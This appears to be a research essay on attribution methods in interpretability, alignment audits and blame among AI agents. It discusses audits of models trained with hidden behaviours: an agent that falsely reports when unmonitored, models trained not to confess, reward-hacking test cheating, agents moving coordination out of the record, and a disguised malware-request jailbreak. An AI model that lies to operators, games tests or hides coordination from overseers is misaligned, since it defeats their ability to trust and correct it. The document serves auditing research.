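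Wang and colleagues used a different greedy search to look for gaps in their circuit. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared how well each still did the task. If the circuit contained everything the model used, the two should have got worse by similar amounts. They did when the researchers removed ten random sets of heads, and also when they removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they chose heads one by one to maximize the difference between the circuit and the model, they found sets for which that difference reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original margin in favor of the right name.

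## What alignment audits lose when attributions must sum

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden goals or harmful behaviours, and what causes them. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's AI agent sometimes gives its operators false reports. In the runs where this happens, nobody is monitoring the agent, it has access to tools, and the stakes are high. The baseline is a monitored, low-stakes run without tools, in which the agent reports honestly. If the three conditions are interchangeable in their effect, any method that treats them alike and makes their shares sum to 1 gives each 1/3. At least three different rules for how the conditions lead to false reports would give those same shares.

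| The agent lies when | Share of each condition | Lies after one condition is removed | Lies after two are removed | Combinations in which it lies, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three conditions hold | 1/3 | No | No | 1 |
| at least two hold | 1/3 | Yes | No | 4 |
| at least one holds | 1/3 | Yes | Yes | 7 |

Suppose the company responds by monitoring every run. If the agent needed all three conditions, the false reports stop. If any two were enough, they continue when the agent has tools and the stakes are high. If any one was enough, they continue when the agent has tools, the stakes are high, or both.

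Unequal shares can mislead too. As with the beetles' temperature and mutations, a 2/3 share for the lack of monitoring would not show whether monitoring every run would stop the false reports.

With three known conditions, the auditor can try all eight combinations. Real audits are harder because the auditor isn't given a list of conditions. A prompt may contain hundreds of words, and a model may have millions of internal features, so auditors rely on tools that score the candidates. These tools have other faults besides requiring scores to sum to a fixed total, and it takes care to tell which fault caused an audit to fail.

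### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at Anthropic for tracing a language model's answer back to the words of the prompt. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. The transcoder uses a much larger set of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each word. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to say "basketball" next.

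The method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes include the prompt's words, the active features and the possible next words. The edge from a source s to a feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w(s→t) is a linear weight. The input to t is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

If this input exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature becomes active.

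The sum is exact because the researchers removed everything non-linear between one feature and the next. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's features. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, and the normalisation denominators at their values from the actual run. Anything the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own. The edges would therefore add up even if the transcoder had learned poor features.

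Additive edges don't imply an additive explanation of the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph has a node for a feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. The model needs such intermediate features because a feature that only adds up its inputs can't pick out the pairs of digits with a given sum. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these pairs use the same four inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

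However, the edges into any one feature are as ambiguous as the three shares of 1/3. Suppose three features each add 1 to the input of a fourth. If the fourth feature's threshold is 2.5, it activates only when all three are active. If the threshold is 0.5, any one is enough. All three edges are 1 in both cases. The edges omit the threshold, but the method still provides it, because researchers can look it up in the transcoder.

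### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues first tested the transcoder without error corrections by running it in place of the MLPs in an 18-layer research model. The modified model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident. The graph for a particular prompt includes the corrections, so it reproduces the original model's output exactly, though possibly by a different mechanism.

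They therefore also compared the graphs with the effects of ablating features in the original model. To estimate one feature's influence on another, they ignored the signs of the edges and rescaled each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. They then multiplied these shares along each path between the two features and added up the products. The rank correlation between this influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72.

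This is good evidence that shares can help predict which single ablations will matter most. It doesn't test whether they predict the effect of ablating several features together, which is where AND and OR differ. The graphs also become less accurate in layers further from an intervention, because errors compound. One layer after the intervention, the predicted and actual effects have a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

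In some cases the graphs miss the important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". It does this by induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

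Both failures result from freezing attention, which the researchers did to make the edges linear. They are a drawback of requiring exact sums, but not of assigning equal shares.

Attribution graphs also leave out suppressed features by default, because an inactive source has a_s = 0 and so all its outgoing edges are 0. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that promote answers like "I can't answer that", which are suppressed by features for familiar people and things. To explain why the model makes something up, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. This changed the baseline from an inactive feature to a similar prompt in which the feature was active.

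Other failures do not come from requiring attributions to sum. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace why. The transcoder had no suitable features for such unusual text, so almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

### Scoring pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. An attention head compares the word it is working on, called the query, with each word it might draw on, called the key. If features describe both words, the score for one query and one key is

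score = Σ a_i × b_j × w_ij, summed over every pair of features i and j

where a_i is the activity of a feature at the query, b_j is the activity of a feature at the key, and w_ij is the head's weight for that pair. With terms for bias and reconstruction error, these products sum exactly to the score. The method therefore still satisfies completeness, but it divides the total among pairs instead of single features.

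The researchers show why this helps by asking a model whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but changing "yellow" to "red" makes it answer "No". In the graphs, broadly similar noun and banana features led to both answers, so the difference had to be explained by the pair scores. Yellow together with banana raised the scores of one group of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. Red together with banana did the reverse. The answer depended on whether the colour matched the fruit, which no score for either one alone could capture.

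To check this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the inputs to these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that the model may accept a statement only if several checks succeed (an AND) but reject it if one fails (an OR). The evidence is tentative, because scaling up the output of just one head of either kind could also flip the answer.

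The extension also explained much of the induction example. Some heads attended to a feature for the names of aunts and uncles, and when the researchers removed that feature from "Sally" in those heads, the model predicted other aunts' names. To get this effect, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many if they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect this difference comes from the Hydra effect, in which later heads compensate for a loss. A pair score for any one head would not reveal such compensation.

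If a hundred features are active at each of two words, splitting one head's score for those words into feature pairs gives 10,000 terms. The pair scores also don't fully explain where a head attends, because its attention to a word depends on how that word's score compares with the others. To calculate each head's contribution, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with another kind of feature extractor, so attributions through the MLPs were no longer linear. For the multiple-choice question, they found that the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed that feature. Scoring more pairs would not reveal the missing parts, because those parts are features.

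### What ignoring interactions costs

A more direct way to measure what is lost by assuming additivity is to choose features with and without accounting for their interactions and compare the results. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) did this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, using transcoders for two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They kept a fixed number of features and used KL divergence, where lower is better, to measure how far the next-word probabilities moved from the original model's.

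The basic method scores each feature separately, multiplying the change in its activity between a normal and a corrupted prompt by the gradient of the output. The extended method re-examines features near the cut-off and gives them a bonus based on their interaction, or "synergy", with features it has already kept. Synergy compares how much of the model's original behaviour two features recover together with how much they recover separately.

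On the task of naming the indirect object, the bonus reduced the divergence for Llama from 1.33 to 1.22 with 50 features. The basic method, which ignores interactions, needed 75 features to reach 1.22, and it also needed about 25 more features for Gemma. But the gain was small compared with the standard deviation of the results, which was about 0.6 for Llama, and it disappeared by 200 features. Ranking features correctly matters less when the number allowed is large enough to include most of the important ones.

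These results probably understate the value of knowing about interactions. The bonus counts only positive synergy, so it can help retain features that work together but doesn't identify redundancy. For example, a feature for words starting with J had a synergy of +0.156 with a feature for given names, and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob". The negative figure suggests the J and Jacob features can partly replace each other. An auditor trying to disable a behaviour would want to know that, even though it doesn't help to reproduce the behaviour with as few features as possible.

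Chen and colleagues also tried choosing features by testing them one at a time. On the indirect-object task, this worked slightly better than the basic method with 50 features but worse with 100 or 200. Replacing a single feature often had no effect because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, so the ranking was essentially random beyond that point.

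### Knowing the causes but not the rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict what a model will do. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case has ten fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. In one scenario, which is close to the example of the lying agent, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. An illustrative rule for this scenario depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk.

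An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's decisions in other cases. Some models gave true explanations when asked, some gave false ones, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that looked inside the model. Those tools matter more when explanations are missing or false, as they might be if a model were hiding something.

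The most useful tool was relevance patching, a variant of gradient scoring that gives each field a score for its effect on the decision. These are the results for models with no training in explaining themselves:

| Information given to the auditor | Finding the relevant fields (F1) | Predicting new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| With relevance patching | 78.4% | 79.7% |
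| With circuit tracing | 60.2% | 73.3% |

The F1 score penalises both missing a relevant field and naming an irrelevant one. Relevance patching improved F1 by 16.8 points but prediction by only 4.7. With rules that used four fields, the gains were 22.7 and 3.6 points.

We would expect this pattern if scores showed which causes mattered but not how they combined. Zhong and colleagues offer another explanation, that the auditor could not recover the exact thresholds. A rule with four fields has 15 decision points, and a numerical field can have a different threshold at each one. Knowing that estimated risk matters doesn't reveal whether the model changes its decision at 60 or 70.

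Ten examples are also too few to reveal a complicated rule. A tree with four fields ends in 16 branches, and if they are equally common, ten random cases will miss about eight of them. Even an auditor who knew every field and threshold would have to guess what the model does in the missed branches, and would predict only about 74% of decisions correctly. With relevance patching, the auditors managed 60.8%. Missing examples therefore explain part of the shortfall. Unknown thresholds and unknown combinations could explain the rest, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

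The study also did not compare scores that must sum to a total with scores that need not. Plain gradient scores, which need not sum, showed the same pattern, with gains of 12 points in finding fields and 2.9 points in prediction. Any loss here comes from giving each field one number, whether or not the numbers sum.

Zhong and colleagues do prove a result that applies to forced sums. Let I be the information that a tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples and any explanation. The best possible gain in accuracy from the tool is then at most

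√(I/2)

Suppose the auditor of the lying agent has seen only the run with all three conditions and the baseline run. The shares are 1/3 each whether the agent lies only when all three conditions hold or whenever at least one does. If these are the only possible rules, the shares give no information about which one the agent follows, so I is 0. The shares therefore can't improve a prediction of what monitoring will do.

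Circuit tracing, the tool based on attribution graphs, gave no reliable gain in any of the three settings. The 1.7-point drop in the table is within the margin of error. Zhong and colleagues did not establish exactly why it failed, but they examined several other tools. Relevance patching gave clearly different scores to fields in the rule and fields outside it. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate states into words, and its scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of whether the model used that field. Changing how these scores add up wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault is in what the tool measures.

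The tools might also do better on less damaged models. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with the same rules but a different training method. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the base model's. The more a model's general abilities improved with retraining, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering its rule. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to treat *Pando*'s ranking of tools as provisional.

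### When the auditor misses the clue

In *Pando*, the auditor knows which decision to explain, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviour may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

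The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI to write many text openings for the model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed what the model had learned to hide. Tools that looked inside the model helped with some of the easier targets, but on average they did worse than conversation alone with models that had received stronger training against confessing.

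Internal features can still give an investigator a useful lead. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into features. The autoencoder found features related to AI governance, so the investigator asked about AI policy without needing to know how much each feature contributed.

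The investigator often had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. None of the tools they tested divides an output into shares, so the gap is evidence of weak auditors and noisy tools, not of a problem with additivity. The test also counts an audit as successful if it identifies the behaviour, so it would not penalise an auditor who found that an agent lies but was wrong about which conditions the lying depends on.

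The gap can remain even with a stronger auditor. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with a model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code with inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

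In tests of three tools for describing a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, none improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but hardly ever connected them. The outputs of one tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

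These tools don't produce shares either, so their failure doesn't count against complete attribution. But the test can miss the causes of overdetermined behaviour, a familiar failure of the but-for test. It treats an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves by at most 15. If either of two phrases in a prompt is enough to cause the behaviour, removing one makes no difference. Removing both would reveal the cause, but the researchers filter out edits that change several things at once because the results are hard to interpret.

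### Tracing behaviour to training data

An auditor may also want to know which training examples led the agent to lie. One common method estimates how a small change in the weight of each example would affect the model's error on a particular output. The auditor can add these estimates to approximate the effect of a group of examples, which assumes that each example's effect doesn't depend on the others in the group.

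Attribution scores can mislead an audit when training documents are duplicated. Suppose either of two identical documents is enough to make an agent lie when nobody is monitoring it. Removing one and retraining changes nothing, so each gets a removal score of 0 and the scores sum to 0, but removing both stops the lying. A gradient-based method gives the copies equal scores because their gradients are identical, so the sum is twice the score of one copy, even though the second copy added nothing. The Shapley value of each document is 1/2, as it would be if the lying required both.

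The three approaches therefore give three different totals for the same pair, and only the Shapley values sum to the actual effect. A group of a thousand similar documents is even harder to audit, because each document may have a negligible score even though the group is responsible. The auditor has to remove the whole group and retrain the model, which takes far more compute than editing a prompt.

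Attribution methods also agree little on the scores of individual examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or just shared words. Gradient and embedding methods produced almost unrelated rankings. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents a method of a different type would rank higher. Accuracy exceeded 65% (guessing would get 50%) only between shared-word and embedding methods.

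Most of these methods measure some form of similarity, and their scores don't have to sum to the model's output. The disagreement is about what influence means. The study didn't retrain models without the highest-ranked documents, so it can't show which methods are right.

### Using shares as a shortlist

The best argument for scoring causes one by one is that it gives auditors a place to start. Nobody can test every combination of a million features, and scores based on gradients take little compute to calculate. In Chen and colleagues' PIE experiments, the 100 features with the highest separate scores reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as 4,000 active features chosen at random. This cut the number of features a person has to examine by a factor of forty, without accounting for interactions.

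A fixed total can even help an auditor shortlist possible causes. If any one of the three conditions is enough to make the agent lie, removing them one at a time gives each a score of 0, and an auditor might discard all three. Shares that sum to 1 can't all be 0, and here all three conditions make the shortlist. The auditor can then test the eight combinations. At 30 responses per combination, the number Karvonen and colleagues use for each prompt, this takes 240 responses.

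The advantage shrinks as the number of redundant causes grows. If fifty features are each enough to produce a behaviour, each gets a share of 1/50, and a cut-off of 5% would remove them all. Auditors can reduce this risk by grouping features with similar roles before they apply a cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues already group features by hand to make their graphs readable, and they suppress whole groups to test hypotheses drawn from the graphs. If the groups omit a backup, though, it will keep the behaviour going after the auditor has suppressed everything on the list.

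## Dividing blame among AI agents and people

Dividing responsibility among agents is closer to the everyday meaning of the phrase than dividing it among words, neurons or training documents, because agents have jobs to do. Suppose a company uses two AI agents and an employee to pay its suppliers. One agent, the planner, works out the amount, the other, the checker, compares it with the invoice, and the employee approves the payment. One day the planner sets the amount too high, the checker misses the error, and the employee approves the payment, so the company overpays.

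To score the planner, the checker and the employee, we have to assume how their errors combined. In the baseline, the planner gets the figure right, the checker stops a wrong figure and the employee rejects one. The company might require both the checker and the employee to sign off before it pays, or only one of them.

| The payment goes out if | Shapley shares: planner, checker, employee | Degrees of responsibility |
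|---|---|---|
| both the checker and the employee pass it | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| either of them passes it | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The planner's error was necessary under both policies, so its degree of responsibility stays at 1, but its Shapley share doubles from the first policy to the second. The degrees of responsibility also show that a better checker would have prevented the overpayment under the first policy but would not have been enough by itself under the second.

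If the company also required a second employee's approval, and that employee missed the error too, everyone's share under the first policy would fall to 1/4, while their degrees of responsibility would stay at 1. A manager could therefore look less responsible under the Shapley value by adding careless reviewers.

Neither measure accounts for the difference in fault between an employee who studied the figure and made an honest mistake and one who approves everything unread.

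### Turning a failed task into a game

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, describe a joint task as a tree of possible moves, which also records what each agent knows when it moves. A group is responsible for a failure if it could have prevented it and no smaller part of the group could have. "Could have" has three meanings:

- Forward: before anyone moves, the group has a plan that guarantees success whatever the others do.
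- Strategic: at some point in the actual run, the group could still have guaranteed success, given what its members knew.
- Causal: the group could have prevented the failure given the others' actual strategies, even if its members had no way of knowing this. This is the but-for test applied to groups.

We can treat the failure as a game in which a group of agents has the value 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then divides responsibility among the agents. The shares sum to 1 unless nobody could have prevented the failure.

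The three meanings can give different shares. In the firing squad where one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksmen can be sure of sparing the prisoner only if all ten hold their fire. Each therefore has a forward share and a strategic share of 1/10, but the marksman with the live bullet has the whole causal share.

An agent's share can also depend on how others would have reacted. Suppose a crash leaves three people needing first aid, and each of four bystanders could save one. The first helps and the other three do not. If nothing would have changed the minds of those three, they each get a causal share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have helped after seeing the third help, the third gets 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

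Baier and colleagues deliberately split responsibility for the broken bottle equally between Suzy and Billy. Halpern's definition clears Billy by holding fixed the fact that his stone did not hit, and they object that nobody decided that it wouldn't. They argue that if two assassins shoot the same person, we hold both responsible even if one bullet arrives first. That is a good reason to hold Billy to account for throwing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which stone broke the bottle.

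### When worse work earns less blame

If developers use blame to train or select agents, it should give the agents a reason to do well. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, find that the Shapley value can instead give them a reason to do badly. Their method divides the gap between a team's performance and the best it could have achieved among the agents. A group's value is how much the team would improve if the group's members switched to their best policies and everyone else carried on as before.

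Suppose a careless writer drafts ten reports, and a checker can either check them or trust the writer. Checking is slow, so if the checker checks the reports, the team finishes only six good ones, whether the writer is careless or careful. If the checker trusts the writer, the team finishes four good reports, but it would have finished ten with a careful writer.

| The checker | Good reports | Shortfall | Shapley blame: writer, checker | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
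|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| checks | 6 | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| trusts | 4 | 6 | 5, 1 | 6, 2 | 3, 1 2/3 |

Checking is the best response to this writer, but the Shapley value still assigns the checker half the blame for the shortfall, so the checker is blamed for the writer's carelessness. If the checker stops checking, its blame falls from 2 to 1 even though the team does worse, because trusting would have worked so well with a careful writer.

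Marginal contribution is how much the team would gain if one agent alone improved. Dividing blame this way makes the checker more responsible for trusting, as it should, but it leaves the first shortfall unexplained and assigns 8 reports' worth of blame for the second, which was 6 reports.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame can satisfy the efficiency, symmetry and null player axioms while also ensuring that an agent never gets more blame for a policy that performs as well or better.

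To see why, suppose the team also finishes six reports when the checker trusts the careless writer. If the checker checks, neither agent can improve the result alone, so each gets a blame of 2. If the checker trusts, the writer alone could recover all four missing reports and the checker could add nothing, so the checker gets a blame of 0. But the team performs equally well either way, so under the further requirement the checker's blame should be the same in both cases.

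Their own rule, average participation, doesn't require the blame to add up to a fixed total. It takes the improvement each group could have made, splits it equally among the members who matter, and averages over all groups. It doesn't reward worse performance as long as the same agents still matter.

The rules were tested in a simulated grid where one agent steers and a second can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans using a model of the first, so it does best when that model is accurate. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned the second agent the least blame when its model was accurate, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values did not.

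Auditors may also have to estimate how the agents behave. In the experiments, using a best guess in the Shapley formula typically assigned an agent too much blame. A more cautious rule gives each agent the least blame it could receive under any plausible policy, but it leaves more of the shortfall unassigned as uncertainty grows.

### Agents who react to what they see

Actual causation raises a different problem when agents act in turn. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the man's wine instead, and the man dies. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's action is a cause of the death, because the man would have lived if the assassin had still poisoned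 the wine but the bodyguard had put the antidote there.

The assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by putting it in the wine instead. The 2022 paper starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. An action in that set is a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Otherwise it is a circumstance. Under this definition, the assassin's action is a cause and the bodyguard's is not.

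The paper also redefines the degree of responsibility. Under the usual definition, an assassin who would have tried again later if the first attempt had not happened gets a degree of 1/2, because a second action has to change as well. An assassin with no such plan gets 1. The new measure gives both 1, so agents can't reduce their responsibility by planning extra misdeeds. The measure can also average over all the causes an agent took part in. The degrees need not sum to 1.

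Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on 250 card games that a team of two agents failed to win. In the six-round games, the agents played 12 cards between them. In at least half of those games, two or more cards that counted as causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition failed the information test, as did three or more under the but-for definition. Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the worst games, depending on the measure. The choice of definition matters, but the experiment can't show that the new one is right, because it uses the new test to identify errors. The method also searches exhaustively through alternative actions and assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy.

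### When the outcome depends on chance

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%.

Their first measure is a yes-or-no version of the NESS test, in which a group of agents is sufficient if its strategies guaranteed the outcome. Both cars pass this test. Its verdicts don't divide responsibility into shares, so there is no total for them to match. The test also requires a guarantee, so if each car had braked 10% of the time, a crash would not have been certain, and neither car would be responsible.

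The second measure is a Shapley value. A group's value is the chance of a crash if its members act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it.

| Cars that act as they did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| first only | 0.6 |
| second only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The first car's degree is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. They sum to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car's degree is higher because its braking would have reduced the risk more.

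This measure satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. Degrees do not always add up across mutually exclusive outcomes when the agents could avoid them, although Mu and Najib claim they do. Suppose one agent can choose action a, which causes a fire half the time, or action b, which causes a flood half the time. If it chooses a, its degree is 1/2 for a fire and 0 for a flood, but 0 for "a fire or a flood", because it could not have made that less likely.

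They suggest subtracting an agent's degree from its reward, so that agents take responsibility into account when choosing what to do. The earlier problem would then affect agents' choices. If the report-writing scores are chances of success out of ten, the checker's degree is 0.2 if it checks and 0.1 if it trusts the careless writer, so the penalty would push it towards trusting.

### Audita

Everything so far assumes a reliable account of what each agent did. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that collects this evidence and then assigns responsibility. Each agent signs every message it sends, cites the messages it acted on and states the effect it intended. A recorder seals the messages so that any later change can be detected.

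After an accident, Audita identifies causes in three steps:

1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. This deals with preemption, as long as the record shows which effects arrived.
2. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the rest and gives each agent a degree of responsibility. A missing action, such as a stop command that nobody sent, can also be a cause.
3. It reruns the events without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls by a set amount.

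Audita then checks whether each agent breached a duty, a test borrowed from negligence law. Suppose the company in the payment example requires both sign-offs, and the employee's only duty was to confirm that the checker had passed the figure. The employee has a degree of 1 but isn't culpable. If the duty was instead to compare the figure with the invoice, the degree is still 1 but the employee is culpable. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the culpability finding flipped in 69.8% of cases.

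Separating cause from fault also protects agents from being framed. In 600 simulated incidents, a malicious agent arranged to do harm only if an innocent agent behaved normally. The innocent agent was a genuine cause each time, with a degree of 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable.

One test used teams of language models solving school maths problems, with deliberately inserted faults. The error is the total difference between the reported degrees of responsibility and the correct ones.

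| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, without the answer key | 0.159 |

The comparison is biased towards Audita, because the "correct" figures are Chockler and Halpern's degrees, adjusted for duties. A Shapley value that satisfied its axioms exactly would still score badly whenever the two definitions differ. Even so, the Shapley value beat Audita with the smallest model tested, by 0.041 to 0.111.

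The second test, CulpaBench, simulates more than 1,000 robot incidents based on patterns in 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors, but the correct answers again follow its own definition. The results for accidents with no culprit are more informative. Language-model judges blamed someone in every run, although the prompt allowed the answer "NONE", while Audita blamed nobody in 300 cases.

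All the evidence comes from simulations. Exact reruns require a fixed model and settings, which may not be available with hosted models, and the computation doubles with each added candidate cause. Audita also can't detect influence outside the record, so it missed some of the responsibility when agents moved 31% of their coordination to other channels.

### Mistakes that a person could have caught

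Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, study systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. When such a system makes an error, they ask whether the person would have made the same error working alone.

| | Responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| The person would have got it right | AI and designer of the flagging rule | 73 |
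| The person would also have got it wrong, and the AI did not flag it | AI and designer of the flagging rule | 83 |
| The person would also have got it wrong, and the AI flagged it | The person | 2 |

The test involved diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a stronger AI model standing in for the doctor. The AI and the designer were responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, but the framework doesn't divide responsibility between them.

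In the middle row, flagging the case would not have changed the diagnosis. Qi and colleagues assign responsibility there anyway, because they think an AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent an error. That is a judgment about duty, whereas under the but-for test the failure to flag caused only the 73 errors in the first row. A hospital deciding whether to improve the flagging rule should look at those 73, since the other 83 would have happened even if the cases had been flagged.

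### Finding the agent and the step

Developers usually want to know where a run went wrong so they can fix it. The standard test is Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best methods in the original 2025 study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

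Du and Chen reran the original methods with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B. Because these runs can't be repeated, they also added a version of Audita that only reads the log.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Model reads it step by step | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Model narrows it down by halves | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Audita, log only | 40.8% | 32.1% |

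Audita has no clear advantage without reruns. Finding the step is also still harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same gap for every method it compares, including its own. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step, because an agent may act many times in one run.

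Researchers also use a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *BLADE* (2026) uses its runs from three differently organised multi-agent systems. The paper's full set of test runs includes both natural failures and errors that researchers inserted, and the paper removes information that would reveal where the inserted errors are.

A method can score low even when it finds a real cause of the failure, because the labels leave out some causes. The label usually marks the earliest step whose error made the run fail. In the payment example that is the planner's wrong figure, so a method that named the checker would score zero, even if the company required both sign-offs and would have avoided the loss with a working checker. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent with a supervising role said nothing about the decisive error and was not labelled as the culprit. Who&When Pro partly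 addresses this because, according to *DeFA* (2026), some of its runs have more than one acceptable answer.
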